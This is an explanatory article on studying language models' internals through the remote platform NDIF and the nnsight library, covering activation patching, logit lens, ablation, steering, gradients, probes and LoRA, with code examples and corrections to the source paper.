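# Studying AI models' internals on remote platforms, without access to the weights

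## What does it mean to study a model's internals without holding its weights?

A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights, or parameters. To find out why a model answers as it does, researchers often need to observe its computation and change parts of it while the model runs. They usually do this by downloading the weights and running the model on their own machines. A remote-internals platform instead keeps a model loaded on its own hardware, runs a researcher's experiment on the model's internals and sends back the results.

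The best documented platform of this kind is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded US service. Researchers write experiments for it with nnsight, an open-source Python library. NDIF hosts open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and its builders designed it for studying models too large for many researchers to run themselves. Its success with these models doesn't establish whether the design would also suit a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights.

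### From a prompt to an answer

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced both tools, uses the prompt "The Louvre is located in the city of" with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of 4,096 numbers for each one. Each of the model's 32 layers then revises these lists in turn.

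A layer of this kind of model, a transformer, has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that something about "Louvre" can reach the final "of", where the model has to produce the next word. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately, and often does the job of retrieving facts, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Both parts add their output to what was there before. If $h_\ell$ is the running total after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

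$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the original token lists plus everything the layers so far have added, so it makes sense to ask how much a single component contributed. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and here "Paris" gets the highest score.

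The weights are the numbers in the matrices of the attention and MLP steps, and they stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the intermediate values, such as $h_\ell$, that the model computes anew for each prompt. For a ten-token prompt, the residual stream across all 32 layers contains about 1.3 million numbers, compared with 8 billion weights. A gradient measures how much a chosen output would change if an internal value changed slightly, such as how much the score for "Paris" would rise if one of the 4,096 numbers at "Louvre" increased a little. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the activations.

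An intervention is a change that a researcher makes to an activation while the model runs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues run a second prompt, "The Colosseum is located in the city of", alongside the first. At layer 5, they replace the activations at the last token of "Louvre" with those from the last token of "Colosseum". The model then completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome". This technique, called activation patching, shows that a single list of numbers at that layer carries enough of the building's identity to determine the answer. Comparing the model's two answers could not have shown where that information was. The result is still partial because, as Barez and colleagues warn, finding one causal pathway does not rule out others that contribute to the same behaviour.

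### Seeing the computation and having the weights

Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access covers all the internals, meaning activations, gradients and weights. Grey-box access lies between them and covers some internals, for example the activations of certain layers without the weights. The level of access limits what a researcher can claim. Barez and colleagues note that tests on inputs and outputs can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. They think verifying that a capability is absent requires analyzing the mechanism, though they acknowledge that such analyses are often incomplete.

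The Louvre experiment shows that a researcher can have white-box access to a model without possessing its weights. The two are easy to confuse because a download gives both. Whichever machine ran the model had to hold the weights in memory, but the researcher only had to name a layer, two positions in the text and the value to copy, and then read the answer.

Existing services offer most of the possible combinations of access to weights and access to internals. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have neither, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. In October 2026, the research cloud Jetstream served gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, through a chat page and a text interface, according to its *Inference Service Overview*, so its users had black-box access to a model whose weights are public. Even a laboratory that has downloaded the weights can be limited to black-box access by its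 software. Popular programs for serving models, such as vLLM, offered only that when Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared them with NDIF, although a laboratory with the weights can always switch to other software. NDIF's users don't hold the weights but can examine and modify each step of the computation.

The separation has limits, because some experiments need the weights themselves, such as those that edit a stored fact by altering a matrix, and nnsight exposes parameters as well as activations. NDIF has users work with a copy of the parameters so that nobody can damage the shared version. This offers no particular protection against someone reading the weights, but NDIF hardly needs any, since the same files are public on Hugging Face, where researchers normally download models.

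### Too large to run, or too valuable to hand out

A university may work remotely because an open model is too big for its machines, or because the developer of a closed model considers the weights too commercially valuable or too dangerous to share. The two arrangements could look identical to the researcher, but they place very different demands on the host. NDIF doesn't need to keep Llama's weights secret, because they are already free to download. The host of a closed model would have to check whether each result it returned revealed part of the weights.

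NDIF belongs to the first case. Its builders call the lack of access to closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude "a key limitation". They maintain that companies could feasibly adopt the design while keeping their weights secret, and they encourage companies to do so. This is in line with earlier proposals for structured access, where people study a model through a controlled interface while the developer keeps the weights. They may be right that this is feasible, but the paper's performance tests measure loading and running times, not whether a determined user could extract the weights.

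Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the limit at about 70 billion parameters for models that a laboratory with high-end graphics processors (GPUs) can run itself. A model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over several machines. According to NVIDIA's *Which inference tools support deploying DeepSeek-R1 in a self-hosted environment*, DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, needs eight of the company's H200 GPUs or sixteen of the older H100s. NDIF describes the resources for this kind of science as "not practical at institutional scale".

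Models described as "too large for a university" are too expensive and fiddly for most universities, but the richest can run them. Harvard's Kempner Institute, in *Deployment and Inference*, points its researchers to tested recipes for running Llama 3.1 405B across several machines. Compression has also made large models easier to run. DeepSeek V4-Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, but its weights take up only about 865 gigabytes and fit on one machine with eight H200s, which the rental firm Spheron priced at $38.40 an hour in November 2026. A week of that costs about $6,450, which is a lot for a student project but manageable for a funded group. The engineering is harder to solve with money, because somebody has to split the model across the GPUs and then make the experiment's own code work with the split.

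### Which models do researchers study?

To measure the effect of these obstacles, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability by Ferrando and colleagues. They excluded works without experiments on models (such as surveys, tutorials, library reports and model cards), papers that studied only closed, custom or non-transformer models, and everything from before 2019, which left 184 papers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. For models without a published score, mostly older ones in the BERT family, they used the score of the model nearest in size.

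Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%. In 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight language model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers. By 2024, the ratio had reached 10.3.

I'd be wary

 of leaning on the exact figures, because the citations of a single survey are not a random sample of the field. Recording only the largest model in each paper works the other way and, if anything, flatters it. The existence of a gap seems secure. Its cause is harder to establish. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reason that capable open models were available and most researchers still used weak ones, so engineering and infrastructure may be part of the explanation.

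Limited hardware may lead people to study small models, but people also choose them for scientific reasons. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests methods for finding circuits, the sets of components that jointly produce a behaviour. Three of its tasks use GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, even though its experiments ran on H100 GPUs that could have handled a far larger one. These tasks come with reference circuits from earlier work, and a test of a method needs a known answer to compare against, even when a hosting service offers larger models.

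The count is out of date, and 40% is now a poor threshold. Llama 3.1 8B is well above it, so the share of papers below it has probably fallen even if nobody has moved to larger models. Model size is a better measure, and evidence from 2026 suggests that most work still uses models well below the largest available. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring models' internals, lists 40 models, and all but two have 32 billion parameters or fewer. The exceptions are Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) is typical of work near the upper end of the main size range. These figures don't give a ratio comparable to the 10.3, though the largest open models have roughly quadrupled in size since Llama 3.1 405B.

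Part of the reason is that the methods are hard to apply to large models. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes the detailed literature as focused on small and mid-sized models, and predicts two difficulties above 70 billion parameters: components in different layers can combine in many more ways, and inspecting attention heads by hand becomes infeasible. Beyond 100 billion, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), tracing causes in fine detail takes a prohibitive amount of computation, and most analyses use coarser units or approximations. A platform that keeps a large model loaded spares researchers the work of setting it up, but every component they examine still takes computing time and thought.

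### The National Deep Inference Fabric

A team at Northeastern University in Boston, led by the computer scientist David Bau, develops NDIF. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds it and announced a grant of $9 million. The award runs from May 2024 to April 2028, and the government had committed $6.19 million of it by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. NDIF's computers are at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. It lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four smaller A40s each, a total of 32 GPUs. Its undated home page marks Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", apparently meaning loaded and ready, and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm". At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B alone would take 810 of the H200 machine's 1,128 gigabytes, so it and DeepSeek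 R1 could hardly stay loaded there together. Another undated version of the page adds gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell, and NDIF offers to load other models on demand. NDIF is free for researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, and anyone can run nnsight on their own hardware. The largest model on either list, DeepSeek R1, dates from January 2025.

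## How does an experiment run on a model that someone else hosts?

The Louvre experiment, which makes Llama 3.1 8B answer "Rome" instead of "Paris", takes about a dozen lines of Python. To run it on NDIF, a researcher installs nnsight with one command and registers for a free key, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published the code for a local run. The version below shortens some names and adds `remote=True`, which sends the job to NDIF.

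```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

lm = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
prompts = ["The Colosseum is located in the city of",
           "The Louvre is located in the city of"]
source, target = 5, 6
layer = lm.model.layers[5]

with lm.trace(prompts, remote=True):
    layer.output[0][1, target, :] = layer.output[0][0, source, :]
    result = lm.output.save()

best = result["logits"][-1, -1].argmax()
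print(lm.tokenizer.decode(best))
```

### What each line does

The `LanguageModel` line names the model by its Hugging Face address. It downloads the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and a description of the model's structure, but not the 16 gigabytes of weights. The next line puts both prompts into one batch, so the model processes them in a single forward pass (one run from input to output). Python counts from zero, so the Colosseum prompt is row 0, the Louvre prompt is row 1, and `layers[5]` is the sixth of the model's 32 layers.

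`with lm.trace(...)` opens what nnsight calls a tracing context. The indented lines describe what should happen while the model runs, and nothing executes until the block ends.

The first indented line does the patching and is easiest to read starting with the right-hand side. `layer.output` is everything the layer returns. The first `[0]` selects the activations, which the version used for the paper returned inside a tuple (a fixed list of items). `[0, source, :]` selects row 0, position 5 and all 4,096 numbers at that position. The left-hand side selects position 6 of the Louvre prompt, and the equals sign overwrites the numbers there with those from the right-hand side.

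`.save()` marks the model's final output to be sent back to the laptop, and nnsight discards every unsaved value. The last two lines are ordinary Python that runs on the laptop. They take the scores at the end of the Louvre prompt, find the token with the highest score and turn it back into text.

The position numbers come from the paper and appear to be off by one. The two prompts differ in length, so the software pads the shorter one, and an equivalent listing in the paper that doesn't use nnsight pads it on the left. The same six words follow both names, so with left padding the last tokens of "Colosseum" and "Louvre" must be in the same column. They can't be in columns 5 and 6, so at least one number points to a neighbouring token. The answer still changed to "Rome", but the error makes it less clear what the experiment shows about where the model represents the building's identity. Counting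 backwards, with -7 for both positions, avoids the problem if each of the six words is a single token.

Without nnsight, a researcher would do the same thing with a hook, a function that PyTorch (the software library underneath most of these models) calls whenever a chosen part of the model runs. The researcher would define the function, attach it to the layer, run the model and then detach the function. The nnsight version is a little shorter, but its main advantage is that the experiment's code doesn't depend on where the weights are or how many GPUs hold them.

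### Reads, writes and the rule against cycles

In the original design, nnsight turned the indented lines into an intervention graph, a list of operations together with the points where they attach to the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define it by starting from the model's own computation graph, $C = (V, A, E)$. The nodes in $A$, called apply nodes, are operations, which here means PyTorch modules such as a layer or its MLP. The nodes in $V$, called variable nodes, are the values that pass between operations. Every arrow in $E$ leads either from a value to an operation that uses it or from an operation to the value it produces:

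$$E \subseteq (V \times A) \cup (A \times V).$$

The graph has no cycles. A value can be an input to many operations. An operation can take many inputs but has only one output, so a module that returns several things counts as returning a single tuple.

A user's edit is a second, much smaller graph, $C' = (V', A', E')$. Getters and setters join it to the model. A getter is an arrow from a value in the model to an operation in the edit, and a setter is an arrow from a value in the edit back to an operation in the model:

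$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A.$$

For the Louvre patch, let $v_5$ be the output of `layers[5]` and $a_6$ the layer after it. The edit then looks like this:

$$v_5 \xrightarrow{\ \text{getter}\ } a'_{\text{copy}} \longrightarrow v' \xrightarrow{\ \text{setter}\ } a_6.$$

The copying operation receives the activations for both prompts, overwrites one list of 4,096 numbers with another, and passes the altered activations to the next layer. The later layers then run as usual. `lm.output.save()` adds another getter at the model's output, but no setter, because it changes nothing.

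Now suppose a researcher wants to read the output of `layers[20]` and write it into the output of `layers[5]` during the same run. The layers from 6 to 20 can't start until they have the altered output of layer 5. That altered output doesn't exist until layer 20 has finished. In the graph, the arrows form a loop:

$$a_6 \to \cdots \to v_{20} \to a'_{\text{copy}} \to v' \to a_6.$$

No order of operations can compute this, and the design forbids it. For every getter edge $(v_i, a'_j)$ and setter edge $(v'_k, a_l)$, the paper requires that no directed path lead from $a_l$ to $v_i$ or from $v'_k$ to $a'_j$. In other words, a write must not affect an earlier step's input through a value that the write needs.

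The condition makes sense only if it applies to each edit separately. If it applied to all of an experiment's reads and writes at once, it would ban the Louvre patch, because the patch's write at layer 5 affects the final output that `.save()` reads. That read is harmless because nothing computed from it goes back into the model.

Even so, the rule excludes one experiment that isn't circular. A researcher might want to copy layer 20's activations for a prompt about the Colosseum into layer 5 for a prompt about the Louvre. The two prompts don't influence each other, so in principle the model could finish the Colosseum prompt first. But they are rows of the same batch, and each module processes the whole batch at once. Layer 5 has therefore already processed the Louvre prompt by the time layer 20 produces activations for the Colosseum prompt, so the experiment needs two runs.

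### How nnsight recorded the graph

When a researcher loaded a model, nnsight built a tree of stand-in objects that matched the model's modules. Reading `.output` from one of them gave a proxy, an object that represented a value the model hadn't computed yet. Python lets a library redefine what indexing, addition and assignment do, and nnsight used this to add a node to the graph whenever the researcher's code did something to a proxy. The two indented lines of the Louvre experiment would produce roughly these nodes:

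1. get the output of `layers[5]`
2. take item 0 of the tuple
3. take row 0, position 5
4. write the result into row 1, position 6
5. get the output of the whole model
6. keep that output

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues covered all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations on tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions) in this way. A researcher could save the finished graph as JSON, a common text format, and then keep it under version control or send it to another machine.

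To run the graph, nnsight attached hooks to the modules that the experiment accessed and removed them afterwards. When the model reached `layers[5]`, the hook ran the nodes that depended on that layer, stopping at any that also needed a value from later in the model. Each node had a count of the later nodes that still needed its value, and nnsight freed the memory when the count reached zero. `.save()` added a node that kept the count above zero, so the value stayed in memory until the end. When an experiment requested a gradient, nnsight attached a hook to the backward pass instead.

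The team considered other interfaces, including one in the style of Penzai, a Google DeepMind tool for models written in JAX, before choosing Python's `with` blocks. It describes the decision in a post on PyTorch's developer forum, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*.

Because nothing runs until the end of the block, an error appears long after the line that caused it, which makes mistakes harder to find. To catch some mistakes earlier, nnsight could first run the experiment on fake tensors, which have a shape and a data type but no contents. This catches a vector of the wrong length before the job joins a queue, but it wouldn't reveal that position 6 is the wrong word, since the shapes match either way.

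### From the laptop to the GPUs and back

nnsight needs to know which modules a model has and what their names are, but it doesn't need the weights for that. On the laptop it builds a "meta" version of the model, in which every weight matrix is a placeholder with only a shape and a data type. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers would take up about 34 megabytes at two bytes per number, while its placeholder needs only a few bytes for the two dimensions and the type. If the researcher leaves out `remote=True`, nnsight replaces the placeholders with the real weights and runs the model locally.

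The meta version also served as a permission check. Its description comes from Hugging Face, where some developers, including Meta, decide who may download their models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reason that a user without permission can't get the description and so can't build a request.

At the end of the `with` block, nnsight serialized the graph into its own JSON format and sent it to NDIF's web server. When the paper appeared, the New England Research Cloud hosted that server, while most of the computing ran on the GPUs of DeltaAI, a system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications.

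The web server put the graph into a shared store and added the job to a queue. NDIF built this part on Ray, an open-source system for distributing Python programs across machines. A routing service then passed the job to the model named in the request. NDIF had already loaded that model into GPU memory, so the job could start without a long wait for the weights to load.

All users of a model share one loaded copy, an arrangement called co-tenancy. In the paper's version, the server finished one user's job before starting the next. Edits didn't accumulate, because each existed only in its own graph and the hooks were removed after every run. The team planned to combine several users' prompts into a single batch later, so that one forward pass could serve them all. Each node of a graph would then record which rows of the batch belonged to its user.

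A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B is too big for one GPU, so NDIF uses tensor parallelism: it cuts the model's large matrices into slices and gives each GPU a slice of every matrix. Each GPU's portion of the model is called a shard. NDIF loads the model by starting with a skeleton that has no weights and filling it in piece by piece, which limits how much unsplit data is in memory at any moment. When a job arrives, shard 0 receives it and passes the complete graph to all the other shards, and no shard starts until they all have it.

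Splitting a model in this way causes a problem for the researcher's code, which refers to positions in the whole model. Another experiment in the paper switches on three neurons, numbers 394, 5,490 and 8,929, in the MLP of `layers[16]` of Llama 3.1 8B. Given the prompt "The truth is the", the altered model continues with "lie" instead of "truth". If a server divided that MLP's 14,336 neurons evenly among eight GPUs, each would hold 1,792. Neuron 5,490 would then be number 114 on the fourth GPU, and neuron 8,929 would be number 1,761 on the fifth. Unless something converted these positions automatically, a researcher would have to rewrite the experiment for each way of splitting the model.

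When the graph needs a value that is split across several GPUs, NDIF's server records how the pieces fit together and gathers them into one complete tensor. It runs the researcher's operations on that tensor, then splits the result the same way so that the model can continue. Code written for a small model can therefore work on a very large one once the researcher changes the model's name and chooses suitable layers and positions. Gathering the pieces adds traffic between GPUs, but only for the values that the experiment uses.

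After the last layer, shard 0 collects the saved values and places them in the web server's store. It then notifies the laptop over a connection that has stayed open, and nnsight downloads the values into the researcher's variables. In the Louvre experiment, the researcher can now use `result` as if the model had run on the laptop.

Saving the model's whole output is wasteful, however. Llama 3.1 gives a score to each of 128,256 possible tokens at every position of both prompts, which comes to about 3 million numbers, or 6 megabytes at two bytes each. The experiment only needs to know which token won at one position. A researcher can do that calculation inside the block instead:

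```python
    best = lm.output["logits"][-1, -1].argmax().save()
```

The server then returns a single integer. In their patching tests, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues likewise have the server compute the difference between the scores of two candidate answers and return only that, so the activations never leave the cluster.

### Several runs in one request

Many experiments need more than one forward pass. If each pass were a separate request, the researcher would have to wait in the queue every time, and download any activation needed later and then upload it again. A session avoids this by collecting several traces and sending them together. The server runs them in order, and a later trace can use a value from an earlier one without saving it.

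A session also makes it possible to copy from a late layer to an early one, which can't happen within a single pass. In the paper's syntax, the experiment that moves the Colosseum's layer 20 activations into layer 5 for the Louvre could look like this:

```python
with lm.session(remote=True):
    with lm.trace("The Colosseum is located in the city of"):
        late = lm.model.layers[20].output[0][0, -7, :]

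    with lm.trace("The Louvre is located in the city of"):
        lm.model.layers[5].output[0][0, -7, :] = late
        best = lm.output["logits"][0, -1].argmax().save()
```

The code doesn't call `.save()` on `late`, so its 4,096 numbers stay on the server. The second trace begins only after the first has finished, so `late` is already a fixed set of numbers and there can be no cycle. `remote=True` appears once, on the session, because the server receives both traces as one job.

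The saving is modest for two passes, but it grows quickly when an experiment involves training. One of the paper's sample programs trains a probe (a small model that learns to predict something from activations) on Llama 3.1 405B. It goes through five short texts 50 times in batches of at most two, which takes 150 forward passes. The laptop sends all of this work in one request. The probe and the software that adjusts it also run on the server, so the laptop doesn't have to do anything between passes. But if the server finishes one request before starting the next, as the paper's version did, users later in the queue have to wait for all 150 passes.

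### From a recorded graph to the user's own Python

Recording a graph of proxies made ordinary programming awkward. For example, a researcher might want to change a layer only if one of its activations exceeds 10. Python would evaluate an ordinary `if` statement before the model had run, when there was no number to compare with 10. Loops had a similar problem. The paper's probe program has to replace Python's standard `list` with nnsight's own version, and another program goes through its training data with a special `session.iter` command.

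Version 0.5 of NDIF's *nnsight* replaced the recorded graph with a different mechanism, which the page for version 0.6.2 describes. At the start of a `with` block, nnsight captures the indented code and skips over it. It then starts the model and runs the captured code in a worker thread, a second line of execution inside the same program. Whenever the code needs a value from the model, the thread waits until the model has computed it and a hook delivers it, then continues.

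In the Louvre experiment, the worker thread stops almost immediately, at `layer.output`, and waits for the model to run its first six layers. The hook on the sixth layer then passes the actual activations to the thread. The thread copies the Colosseum activations into the Louvre prompt and continues to the next line, which needs the model's final output. It waits again while the model runs the remaining 26 layers on the altered activations, then receives the final output and saves it.

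Because the thread works with real tensors, an `if` statement can test them and an ordinary `print` can display them. The original getters attached only to the inputs and outputs of modules. nnsight's `.source` feature rewrites a module's code so that a researcher can also read or change individual operations inside it, such as one step of the attention calculation.

In exchange, the order of the lines now matters more. Code has to use the model's values in the order the model produces them, because the thread can't go back. If a researcher asks for the output of layer 5 and then for that of layer 2, layer 2 has already run. NDIF warns of a deadlock, in which the thread waits for a value that will never come, and lists an `OutOfOrderError` for the same mistake. The old system accepted independent reads in any order, because they form no cycle in the recorded graph, and ran each one when the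 model reached the relevant layer. nnsight no longer has to check a graph for cycles. A write that depends on a later layer now fails because the model has already passed the point where the write would apply.

To read values in a different order, a researcher can put the reads into separate `invoke` blocks. An `invoke` block adds a prompt to the batch or, if it has no prompt, works on the whole batch. Each block has its own worker thread, and the threads take turns, so two never change a value at the same time.

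Waiting threads also cause a problem in experiments on longer answers. A model produces text one token at a time, and the command `tracer.iter[:]` repeats part of an experiment for every new token. The loop has no upper limit, so after the last token the thread keeps waiting for another, and any lines after the loop never run. The page for version 0.8.4 of NDIF's *nnsight* recommends a fixed range, such as `tracer.iter[:5]` for five tokens.

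With the new mechanism, the worker thread has to run close to the model, or else every activation it used would have to cross the internet and back. So since the 0.5 series, nnsight has sent the user's code to the server, which runs it there. This gives researchers more freedom than a list of 217 operations did, but it also raises a security concern. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had themselves called it unsafe for several users to share a model when each could run arbitrary code.

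### What the current release accepts

NDIF released version 0.8.4 on November 23, 2026. It loads language models through a class named `TransformersModel`, and some of the indexing in older programs no longer fits. Layers of GPT-2, which the documentation uses for most examples, returned a tuple under version 0.6.2 and return a plain tensor under 0.8.4. The current remote example for Llama 3.1 8B also reads a layer's output without an index. In current syntax, the Louvre experiment would probably look like this, with the same prompts as before and the researcher's key stored in `my_key`:

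```python
from nnsight import CONFIG, TransformersModel

lm = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")
layer = lm.model.layers[5]
CONFIG.set_default_api_key(my_key)

with lm.trace(prompts, remote=True):
    layer.output[1, -7, :] = layer.output[0, -7, :]
    best = lm.output.logits[-1, -1].argmax().save()

print(lm.tokenizer.decode(best))
```

Running the paper's original patch line on a plain tensor would stop the program with an error, because the extra `[0]` would select the first prompt and leave too few dimensions. Other old code could fail without warning. For example, `layer.output[0][:] = 0` used to set a layer's activations to zero for every prompt in the batch. With a plain tensor, it does so only for the first prompt, and the results for the others look normal. NDIF suggests printing the model or a module's `.source` to see what shape to expect.

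According to the nnsight 0.8.4 documentation, a user supplies a key, names a model, adds `remote=True` to a trace and marks the values to return. NDIF says the same trace works on a laptop and on its servers. The release's main page doesn't specify the format in which the code is sent, or which Python packages and functions the server allows. The format matters because nnsight 0.8.4 supports Python 3.10 to 3.14, and Python's bytecode changes between versions. Code compiled on the laptop might therefore not run on the server, whereas source text usually would.

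"The same trace" therefore covers the operations in NDIF's remote example, which reads a layer and saves the result, and very probably covers edits like the Louvre patch. Code that relies on the researcher's own computer is less certain to be covered. The server cannot read files on the researcher's laptop, and it can use a function from the researcher's private package only if nnsight sends that function and the server allows it to run. A short remote trial will show whether a particular experiment works before the researcher builds a long session around it.

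## Which experiments can be done this way, and which cannot?

Most standard methods for studying a model's internals work remotely, because they read or change values while the model runs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues claim that nnsight can express any experiment that a researcher could write with ordinary PyTorch hooks. A shared service such as NDIF is more limited, because it chooses which models to load and in which number format, and its users share the GPUs. Some experiments that are valid nnsight code may therefore be impossible to run there.

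The table lists the main methods, starting with those that disturb the model least. The sizes are for Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers.

| Method | What it measures | What the server computes | What has to come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Which values the model produces for an input | One forward pass | 8,192 numbers per layer and position, or a summary of them |
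| Decoding a middle layer (logit lens) | Which next word that layer already favours | One forward pass, plus the model's final step applied early | A few tokens per layer |
| Activation patching | Whether the values at one location determine the answer | A pass on each of two prompts, with values copied between them | One score or token per patch |
| Removing a component (ablation) | Whether the answer depends on that component | One normal pass and one pass per removal | One score per removal |
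| Steering with an added vector | Whether a direction in the activations causes a behaviour | One pass per generated token, adding the vector each time | The generated text |
| Gradients and attribution patching | How sensitive the answer is to each activation | Two forward passes and one backward pass | One estimate per location |
| Training a linear probe | Whether a simple formula can recover some information from the activations | Forward passes over labelled examples, then a small training job | 8,193 numbers for a yes-or-no probe |
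| Training a small adapter (LoRA) | Which behaviour a small trained change can produce | Forward and backward passes for every batch | The adapter, which has 65,536 numbers in the NDIF paper's example |

### Reading and decoding activations

A single activation vector from Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 16 kilobytes, but researchers often need only a summary of it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examines how much each layer adds to the residual stream. The server can calculate this by dividing the length of the vector each layer adds by the length of the residual stream vector, then return one ratio per layer.

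The logit lens turns a middle layer's activations into words. It takes the running total $h_\ell$ and treats it as if it had come from the last layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_{\text{out}}\big).$$

Here Norm is a rescaling step, $W_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix that produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In nnsight's current syntax, this should decode the 41st of the 80 layers, where `lm` is Llama 3.1 70B:

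```python
with lm.trace("The Louvre is located in the city of", remote=True):
    hidden = lm.model.layers[40].output
    word = lm.lm_head(lm.model.norm(hidden))[0, -1].argmax().save()
```

The example in NDIF's documentation decodes GPT-2's last block, so the " Paris" it prints is the model's own answer. The lens is informative at earlier layers, where it shows how soon that answer appears. If it prints nonsense at those layers, the information may still be there, because the model's final step was trained on the last layer's activations and earlier layers may represent the same fact differently.

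Neither method can show that the model uses what the researcher has found. For that, the researcher has to change something.

### Patching, removing and steering

Activation patching, the method in the Louvre experiment, tests one location at a time. Testing every layer at every position of a ten-token prompt on an 80-layer model takes 800 patched runs. Each run returns a single score, so there is little data to send back, but the runs add up to a lot of computation.

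Removing a component is easy to get wrong. The quick-start example in NDIF's documentation sets the output of GPT-2's first block to zero. A block's output is the whole running total, so this deletes the original token lists as well as the block's own contribution. Making the block's output equal to its input removes only the contribution, and nnsight has a `skip()` command for bypassing modules. An MLP or attention step is simpler to remove. The model adds the step's output to the running total, so setting that output to zero removes only that component.

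The model may also never normally produce a value of zero there, in which case the damage is weak evidence about the component's usual role. Csordás and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their tests by replacing a token's activations with an average over many examples.

In steering, the server adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream at a chosen layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v.$$

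A common choice for $v$ is the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones. If adding $v$ makes the model more polite, the direction has a causal effect on politeness. The researcher sends 8,192 numbers and gets text back. Choosing $\alpha$ takes trial and error, because a value that is too small has no effect and one that is too large makes the text incoherent.

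### Gradients as a shortcut

Attribution patching estimates the results of all 800 patches at once. If $a$ is an activation in the original run, $a'$ is the corresponding activation from the other prompt and $m$ is the score of interest, then

$$\text{effect of the patch} \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

The server runs each prompt once and makes one backward pass on the original, which gives $\partial m / \partial a$ at every location. The formula assumes that the score changes in proportion to the activation. This assumption works well for small changes but can fail badly for large ones, so researchers usually confirm the strongest candidates with real patches.

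Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include a remote program that saves the activations and gradients of every chosen component at all positions, sends them to the laptop and only then selects the position of interest. If the program selected the position and did the multiplication on the server, it would need to return only one number per location.

A hosted model normally has gradients switched off for its weights, which saves memory, so the researcher has to switch them on for a particular activation. The server then has to keep the intermediate values from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. A prompt that fits in memory for reading and patching activations can therefore be too long for computing gradients.

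### Training a probe or an adapter on the server

A linear probe uses a weighted sum of activations to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. The researcher can download the activations and train the probe locally, or train it on the server and download only the finished probe. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. The researcher can test whether the model does by steering along the probe's direction.

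The remote probe in the NDIF paper is a less common kind. It tries to predict all the activations after the second layer of Llama 3.1 405B from those after the first, which would show how far the second layer behaves like a simple linear formula. As printed, the program would stop with an error because it creates a probe for vectors of 4,096 numbers, the width of the 8-billion-parameter model, while the 405-billion-parameter model uses 16,384. Its training texts are single words such as "some" and "text", so it is better read as a demonstration of the syntax than as an experiment. At the correct width, the probe would have about 268 million weights and take up roughly a gigabyte, while a probe for a yes-or-no question would have 16,385 weights.

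LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes a model's behaviour by training a small addition and leaving the original weights alone. The paper's program attaches one to the MLP in the last layer of Llama 3.1 70B. It multiplies the MLP's input $x$ by a narrow matrix $A$ and then by a second matrix $B$, and adds the result to the MLP's output:

$$y = \mathrm{MLP}(x) + xAB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{8192\times 4},\quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{4\times 8192}.$$

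This gives 65,536 trainable numbers, less than a millionth of the model's total. The server creates both matrices and the optimizer, the routine that adjusts them, so the laptop doesn't have to upload them. For each batch, the server runs the model, compares the output with the desired answer, calculates the gradients and updates $A$ and $B$. It then sends the finished matrices to the laptop, and the researcher can include them in later requests to use the adapted model.

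The training data consists of 100 copies of a single underscore, each paired with the answer " Paris". Batches of ten give ten updates, after which the model should answer "Paris" whenever it sees an underscore. The adapter is also in the last layer, where training takes the least computation because the backward pass is short. For an adapter in the first layer, gradients would have to be computed back through the other 79.

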